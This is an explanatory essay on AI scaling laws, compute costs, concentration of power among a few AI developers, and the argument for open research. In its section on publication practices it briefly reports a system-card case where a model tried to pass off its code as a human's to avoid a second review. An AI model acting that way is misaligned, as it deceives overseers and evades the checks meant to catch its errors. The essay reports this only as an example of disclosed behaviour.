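# AI scaling, concentration of power and the case for open research

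## Background: how scaling works and what "open" means in AI

Scaling means improving artificial intelligence (AI) models by training them with more computing power and data. Larger training runs account for most of the past decade's gains in AI capabilities, and they have become very expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. Open research means publishing methods, results, code, data and models so that others can check and build on them. Its supporters see it as a way to keep capable AI in many hands even if only a few companies can afford to build the strongest models.

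### Training and inference

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training is the search for good weights. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. Post-training then refines the model with narrower examples and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing what the simple process of learning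 to predict has already produced.

Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone asks a question, the model computes an answer token by token without changing its weights.

Training and inference consist of the same arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives the usual estimate of how much each requires. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token. Training needs about 6N per token, because the model must also work out how to change its weights, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the prediction. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and each token it processes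 afterwards takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. By this estimate, Chinchilla would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens in use for inference to match the compute used in training. That is not much for a popular service, since a billion users would reach it at about 3,000 words each.

Nearly all of these operations are multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, and most do not depend on one another's results, so a suitable chip can do thousands at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) work this way, so training and inference both run on them and draw on the same supply. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. The largest known data centre, which belongs to SpaceX, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*,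 a running record of the industry kept by the research group Epoch AI.

Since late 2024, inference compute has affected the quality of a model's answers as well as the number of users it can serve. Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps take more compute. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), performance usually rises predictably with extra inference compute over a wide range, and then the returns diminish. Two people using the same model can therefore get different results if one can pay for more compute per question.

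### What ten times more compute buys

Researchers compare larger and smaller models using a measure of error, and the standard one is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 1.61 for a probability of 20%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for 100%. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

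A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the resources used. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1993 and 2017. The laws that shaped the language model industry come from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made little difference within a wide range. A company could therefore use small, cheap experiments to forecast the results of a large, expensive run.

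In its common form the law reads

$$L(C) = A \cdot C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of natural text, since even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7, which give the following values. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the true next token.

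| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Average probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 14.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 16.5% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.700 | 18.3% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor, so the absolute gain shrinks from 0.061 for the first step in the table to 0.043 for the next. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 87 times the compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months and multiplies the training cost by six.

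These numbers call for some caution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a scaling law is a local empirical fit, not a theorem. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to models of at most 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows of the table are long extrapolations. The constants are also uncertain. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares the original fit with a later correction that has a floor of about 1.82 and an exponent of about 0.178. Under the corrected fit, a tenfold increase removes 34% of the remaining loss.

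The 2020 and 2022 papers disagreed on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of its parameters and over four times its data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to the 2020 paper's small models and incomplete parameter counts.

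The resulting practical rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but it minimises only the compute used for training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a small model on far more data than that, because a small model takes less compute to run. This matters to anyone without a data centre, since small, heavily trained models can run on modest hardware.

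Better methods also shift the whole curve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, it doubles effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues take algorithmic progress to multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, even without additional chips.

OpenAI's chart of its own models shows how far a real trend can depart from a formula with fixed constants. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Steady growth in compute would have produced ever smaller yearly drops, so either compute grew much faster or OpenAI found better methods or data. Outsiders cannot tell which because the chart does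 not show how much compute each model took, an omission Raschka regrets. The loss was also measured on a small sample of OpenAI's own code.

Loss also leaves out post-training. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, infers from this that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. Arguments from the formula alone, in either direction, therefore cover only one of several stages.

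### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven ways of releasing a model, from no outside access to full publication without restrictions, but most of the debate concerns three. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-6.2, only through its owner's service. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi, subject to its licence. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 or Pythia from the group EleutherAI, also includes its training data and code.

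| What an outsider can do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Only through the owner's service, while the owner permits it | On any sufficient hardware, indefinitely | As with open weights |
| Adapt | By instructions, or by further training if the owner offers it | By changing the weights directly | Also by changing the data or code and training again |
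| Inspect | Outputs only | Weights and internal calculations | Also the training data and code |
| Reproduce | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because people often call open-weight models "open source". Weights are the product of training, and researchers cannot tell from them which texts the developer used or how it filtered them. They may therefore be unable to find out whether a model learned to solve a problem or memorised its answer. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, reserves "open source" for releases that include data and code. Lambert also calls openness a spectrum, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

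Open weights give users control that the owner of a closed model keeps. That owner can monitor users, cut them off, or replace the model overnight, whereas nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a small language community can train it further on its own texts. Users can also remove the safeguards against harmful use, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a fix.

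Not everyone who can download an open-weight model has the hardware to run it. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at the common two bytes each, roughly ten times the memory of one H100 GPU. Many users of large open-weight models therefore rent hardware or pay a hosting company, although they can choose among hosts.

### Answers, models and the means to make the next one

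Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning steps written out, and trains the student to imitate them. This can take little data and money. Bengio and colleagues describe students that gained strong abilities from as few as 1,000 examples, and a case in which DeepSeek used outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine another of its models for a reported $10,000 or so, excluding the earlier pre-training. The teacher need not be open, because the developer needs only its answers. But distillation requires an existing teacher, so it can spread the abilities of frontier models but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

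Debates about access to AI often conflate access to a model's answers, access to the model itself, and the ability to make the next model. A subscription buys access to answers, which can be cheap and nearly universal while one company still sets the terms. Access to the model means holding its weights. This frees users from the owner's terms, but the model's abilities stay fixed at the date of release unless users can train it further. Making the next model takes chips, data, money and expertise. A full release provides much of the knowledge needed, but not the chips. Distillation makes the first two kinds of access less distinct, because it lets people use a model's answers to train a model of their own. It helps much less with building a model stronger than any it learns from.

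The dispute over scaling and openness concerns two claims. The first is that scaling concentrates power, leaving a few actors to decide who may use, build or study capable AI, and on what terms. The second is that open research is needed to counter this. Lambert lists concern about concentrated power among the main reasons people want open models, and asks how anyone could trust a single group to govern the technology safely. Someone could accept the first claim but reject the second, for instance by arguing that publishing weights does not change who owns the chips. Either claim may also hold for one kind of access but not another. For example, billions of people could use a capable model while only a handful of companies could build its successor.

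## The view that scaling concentrates power

The argument that scaling concentrates power begins with costs. A frontier model is very expensive to create and much cheaper to run, so a company's cost per answer falls as it sells more answers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company could serve all customers at a lower total cost than two or more could. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described competition as fierce. They kept the economic argument but treated concentration as a future risk.

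### Why large sellers have lower costs

Training is a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once however many customers it later has. Adapting a trained model to a particular use costs much less, and running it adds a small cost for each token. The average cost per token is

$$AC = \frac{F}{Q} + c$$

F is the cost of training, Q is the number of tokens sold, and c is the cost of running the model for one token.

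In a hypothetical example, two developers each spend $2 billion to train equally good models and $2 per million tokens to run them. One sells ten times as much as the other.

| | Large seller | Small seller |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Training cost per million tokens | $2 | $20 |
| Running cost per million tokens | $2 | $2 |
| Average cost per million tokens | $4 | $22 |

At a price of $10 per million tokens, the large seller earns $6 billion and the small one loses $1.2 billion, although their engineers are equally efficient. To match the large seller's costs, the small one would have to sell ten times as much and find investors to cover its losses until then.

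The advantage shrinks if running costs are high. If both companies paid $20 to run a million tokens instead of $2, their average costs would be $22 and $40, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 5.5. That matters now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. The large seller in the example also splits its spending evenly, with $2 billion for each, so its advantage over a seller a tenth its size is plausible.

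Training costs also limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose customers buy 10¹⁵ tokens at $10 per million, leaving $8 billion after running costs. That pays for four training runs at $2 billion each. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a new model would cost $7 billion a year later. The market could then pay for only one training run if sales stayed the same, but could still pay for four if sales also grew 3.5-fold.

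Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether training costs or expected profits would grow faster. So far, revenue has kept ahead of training costs at the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualised revenue (the current pace of sales extended to a full year) more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. So rising training costs have not yet made the market too small for several developers. But much of this growth went to two companies, as it would if the market were closing to everyone else.

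Economies of scope add to the advantage of size. A general-purpose model can correct prose, plan holidays, check code and give health advice, so its owner can spread the cost of training it over many industries. A rival that builds a model for only one of those uses has to recover the whole cost from that use. The rival may still have an advantage in data. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a shoe manufacturer, which has production records that no AI developer has.

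### Chips, people and data

A new developer also needs inputs that its established rivals have already secured, and compute is the scarcest of them. Korinek and Vipra contrast the lively competition among model developers in 2024 with the chip market, where Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98% of data-centre GPU sales. That estimate excludes Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs and which Epoch AI later counted as almost a fifth of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's position is therefore weaker than 98% suggests, but a new developer still has few suppliers to choose from.

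Shortages make this worse. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reports that demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. When the largest buyers bid up the price, everyone else who rents chips pays more too.

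Researchers who want to work on the strongest models prefer employers with enough compute to build them, and some companies use access to compute as a recruiting tool. A newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Vipra and Korinek expected these barriers to matter much less for models somewhat behind the frontier, because more engineers know how to build them and the necessary chips are cheaper. They predicted a concentrated market for frontier models and strong competition among less advanced ones.

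Data gives a more mixed advantage. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, and a growing number of websites block the programs that collect text for AI training. Korinek and Vipra cite one count in which 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's programs. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, but that takes more compute, which is also scarce.

Conversations with users can also improve a model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. This loop helped to create the monopolies in web search and social media. Korinek and Vipra think it is weaker for language models, because user data is not their main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging company can benefit more than the leader from additional data if the returns to data fall quickly enough. Korinek and Vipra worry more about a loop in AI research. A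 developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, so a small lead could grow. A later section examines whether leads in performance do grow this way.

### Ties to the cloud companies

Most independent developers rent chips from companies that also build their own models. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent it much of its compute. Economists call such links between stages of production vertical integration. Here the stages are chips, data centres, models and the products that contain them.

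Integration can lower prices because an integrated company does not have to pay a supplier's profit margin at every stage. But it can also let a supplier harm customers that are also its competitors. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, which had begun developing its own models, could use its control of OpenAI's compute to strangle the company. That has not happened, and OpenAI has since signed cloud contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Rivals have preferred to sell compute rather than withhold it, at least when dealing with the largest customers.

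Smaller developers have done less well. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. These deals can have the effect of a takeover without legally being one. Korinek and Vipra suspect that all three start-ups had realised how quickly the cost of staying at the frontier was rising.

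### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and studies of individual data centres. Epoch AI tracks purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and converts each type into H100-equivalents by its highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The data do not cover every owner, and rated speed is only a rough guide to a chip's practical usefulness.

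The cost of taking part keeps rising even though chips are improving. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while training cost grows 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which roughly accounts for the difference.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to $433 million in the whole of 2023 and to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure exceeds the $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026 in the company's filing for a stock-market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports from the amended filing that Anthropic has compute commitments of $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter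 revenue.

Few newcomers could sign contracts of that size, but a developer does not need to be rich already. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion (Hutcheson, 2026, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*). Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. Lenders will evidently finance a developer on its prospects, although Anthropic was already one of the leading developers at the time.

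Ownership figures overstate how much of the world's compute goes into frontier models, because much of the hyperscalers' hardware serves cloud customers or selects advertisements and videos. Epoch AI estimated the total compute that each of the five best-equipped developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. It relied on disclosed power capacity where it could, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own studies of data centres. The last column below shows its median estimates as shares of the 16 million H100-equivalents that it thinks were in operation at the time.

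| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million total, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the five developers probably used less than half. But that total is based on the assumption that chips start work about three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers' share was 51%. Either way, others used a great deal of compute. Epoch AI lists the likely users as including smaller language-model companies, services that run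 open-weight models, and developers of AI for biology, robotics and video.

That could change within a few years. Epoch AI offers a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

$$s(t) = 0.20 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

| Years from the start | Share of the two companies | Growth of everyone else's compute in that year |
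|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

Epoch AI rounds the result to about 80% within five years. The growth rates are based on recent experience, as OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 and the world's tripled in 2025. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, shows that the two companies would reach 84% only if everyone else's compute almost stopped growing. This is the weak point of the illustration, because Google, Meta and every government and company with AI plans would have to accept being outbid. The illustration also assumes that the chip industry can keep tripling the world's compute. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing this fast unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. The calculation shows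 that the remaining compute could run out quickly, but it doesn't predict that two companies will take it.

### From market share to power

A large market share becomes power when its holder can make decisions that others have to accept. The most familiar of these is the price. AI prices have mostly fallen, although in theory a company without serious rivals charges more and sells less. OpenAI cut its price for generating a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4's release. Vipra and Korinek warn that a company may sell below cost until its rivals give up, and then charge more to customers who have built their businesses on its model. Such a strategy is hard to prove, as they also note, because only the discounts are on record and the later price rise is a prediction.

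AI companies already set the terms on which people use their services, which Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls private governance. A provider's terms can determine what research its customers may do, how long it keeps their data and when it may suspend an account. Marciniak sees the greatest danger where people need a service to take part in economic or social life, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the provider makes its decisions and have nobody to appeal to. These four conditions are a useful test. Many chatbot users would not meet the second today because they can switch to a competitor. Marciniak argues from examples and does not measure how often all four conditions occur together.

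Developers also decide who gets a model first. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to selected companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, putting those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been an early investor in Stripe. Vipra and Korinek predict that as developers move into their customers' industries, they will be more tempted to cut off companies that compete with them.

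AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping and booking for their users, could give developers a further kind of control. Vipra and Korinek pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot ordering groceries also chooses the shop, or at least which shops the user sees. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few companies could come to control such choices across consumer markets. Agents have only recently become mass-market products, so there is little experience to judge the warning by.

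Attempts to influence regulation are better documented. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to regulate the companies that apply general-purpose models rather than those that make them. The heads of Google and OpenAI have also asked for more regulation. That could serve the public and still protect their position, because the cost of complying is largely fixed. It adds to F in the formula above, which is a larger burden per sale for companies that sell less. In the debate over slowing AI development, the leading companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which protects competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. None of this proves that the companies get the rules they want. Regulators in both the United States and Europe are also investigating the risk of monopoly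 in key parts of the AI industry, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026).

### Concentration between countries

Compute is distributed more unequally between countries than between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers, and that their share has been falling. The estimate leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably makes little difference, since one study put it at over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, compared with a world total equal to about 20 million H100s. Rented compute could matter more, but Epoch AI gives no figure for it. China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

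Governments have already used chip controls as a policy tool. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia was selling in China, official Nvidia exports there paused. Huawei then became China's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. The episode shows that a country can restrict a rival's access to compute and that the rival will look for substitutes.

Countries without a leading developer depend on decisions made elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic released their first models late in Europe, and fear a lasting divide if strict rules drive foreign companies away. These countries' governments have to weigh any rule against the chance that their citizens will get the next model later or not at all, which gives the companies some influence even if they never lobby.

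The largest claims concern political and military power. Korinek and Vipra argue that if one company built an AI able to do all human cognitive work, the company's control of it would amount to "an unprecedented accumulation of power" reaching far beyond the economy. They call the underlying vision of AI speculative. A decisive military advantage is also a forecast, and it would require more than market share. Armed forces would have to gain a great deal from slightly better models, their opponents would have to be unable to obtain or copy something nearly as good, and the company's own government would have to be willing to use the lead or unable to stop others from using it. Whether opponents could catch up depends on how long a technical lead lasts.

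### A few rivals or a single winner

The strongest evidence against natural monopoly is that the leading company keeps changing. On 4 November 2024, the four best models from different developers were so close that users would have preferred the first to the fourth only 57.7% of the time. One of the four developers, xAI, was less than two years old. In late October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of overall ability (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. All three companies are among the five with the most compute, so the changes at the top are evidence against a single winner but not against a closed group.

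Falling prices are weaker evidence against monopoly than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fall also has reason to lower its price, and a company trying to drive out its rivals may sell at a loss. Profits would be more informative, and so far they do not look like a monopolist's. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third on revenue of $17 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports slowing growth. A high margin over running costs would not prove monopoly, since the large seller in the worked example has to charge twice its running cost just to break even.

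Defenders of the concentration argument reply that fierce competition can come before a monopoly. In the early years of search engines and online marketplaces, many companies accepted losses in the hope of winning the whole market, and most of them ran out of money. AI developers have a similar problem. Korinek and Vipra report that prices in 2024 barely covered running costs, and such prices are too low to recover the cost of training. Unless prices or sales rise enough, some developers will have to leave. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects that a collapse in AI investment could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with the railways. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both competition and its absence would count as evidence for it. A fair test would be whether companies leave the frontier faster than new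 ones reach it, and whether the survivors then raise prices.

Open competition and a single winner are not the only possible outcomes. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how much capital a new developer needs and whether customers see competing models as interchangeable.

| | New developers need little capital | New developers need a great deal of capital |
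|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | "Generic AI": many suppliers, as with medicines whose patents have expired | "Brent Crude AI": a few very large suppliers of a uniform product, as with oil |
| Models differ | "Specialized Frontiers": different leaders in different niches | "Big AI": a few technology giants with models others cannot match |

The spending figures place today's frontier in the right-hand column. The close rankings make it look more like the oil market than like "Big AI", although that could change if one developer pulled ahead. Both are oligopolies, markets with a few large sellers, and an oligopoly gives each seller much less power than a monopoly. If several companies offer similar models, a customer who dislikes one company's price or terms can go to another. The sellers might still collude. Vipra and Korinek suggest they could do so on prices, release dates and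 lenient tests of one another's models, though they knew of no case in 2023. The rivals may also depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, which could then impose terms on all of them.

Market shares alone don't show how much power these companies have. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of bottlenecks in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, since efficient companies also win large shares. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic and finds it hard to get comparable data for the whole market. Revenue figures, for instance, leave out open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Products based on OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of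 2023, and two years later OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute. These figures measure different things at different dates, and neither shows how easily a customer could leave.

The argument that scaling concentrates power is strongest for the power to build frontier models. Competition lets a customer turned away by one company go to another, but it doesn't help a developer who lacks the billions of dollars for compute needed to build one. Even if five or six companies competed hard on price, they would still decide what the most capable models can do, which languages and uses get attention, and when new models are released.

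## The view that open research must be kept

Supporters of open research accept that frontier models are expensive, but they don't want the ability to work on AI to depend on money. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and warns of a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can do leading work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Konwinski agrees that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects to letting a few companies manage those dangers alone, because "good intentions are not a governance system".

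Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, told Time in 2023 that the biggest risk was "power and understanding controlled and concentrated in the hands of a few". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, worries most about information. People increasingly get their answers from AI assistants, and LeCun fears for languages, cultures and democracy if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants. LeCun told the United Nations Open Source Week, "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system." Belshaw (2026) transcribed the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

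Lambert connects these concerns to two older traditions in software. The free software movement, which Lambert dates from 1985, holds that people should control the programs they use. The open-source movement, which dates from 1998, argues on practical grounds that openness produces better software.

### How leading developers stopped publishing their methods

For most of the 2010s, leading AI researchers published their methods. When OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. In June 2017 researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A year later OpenAI used that design in the first GPT model.

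*The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI then moved away from its founding promise. Scaling was a large part of the reason. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, and $120 million in 2019 and 2020 combined. Its leaders had concluded in 2017 that a non-profit could not raise enough money for the compute they wanted. In 2019 they set up a capped-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and a company with investors has a reason to keep useful results from its competitors.

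OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contained both sides of today's dispute. In it, the company promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power" and predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model as too dangerous to release all at once. It then released the model in stages, ending with the full version that November. In 2020 it still published detailed papers on its scaling laws and GPT-3, but it offered GPT-3 itself only through its own service.

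The largest change came in March 2023, when OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said of its earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, replied that scientists can hardly rely on results they cannot verify or replicate. Competition and safety are hard to separate as reasons, because a developer that fears a dangerous race would keep the same details secret as one that fears losing customers.

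Anthropic's publications in 2026 are long and detailed, but mostly about how its models behave. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages and includes unflattering cases, such as one where the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The section on training is less than a page long. In it, Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, but doesn't give the amounts, the size of the model or the compute. Fable 5 scored much higher than earlier models, and outsiders could only guess why, just as they could only guess why the loss fell on OpenAI's chart.

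Other developers became more open. Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, a month before the GPT-4 report, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI later released the weights of much stronger models. OpenAI itself published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its data and code that November. Good weights therefore became easier to get while it became harder to learn how the strongest models were made.

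### Two losses of access in June 2026

Supporters of openness often cite two events from a single week. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, then the strongest model available to the general public. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it would deliberately weaken the model's help with some work on frontier models, such as building pre-training software or designing AI chips. It would do this by altering the user's request, steering the model's internal calculations or adjusting a small part of its weights, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on Lambert's blog Interconnects, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

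Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without similar safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is weak evidence about the harm, because Anthropic had aimed the measure at the few people who might build a rival.

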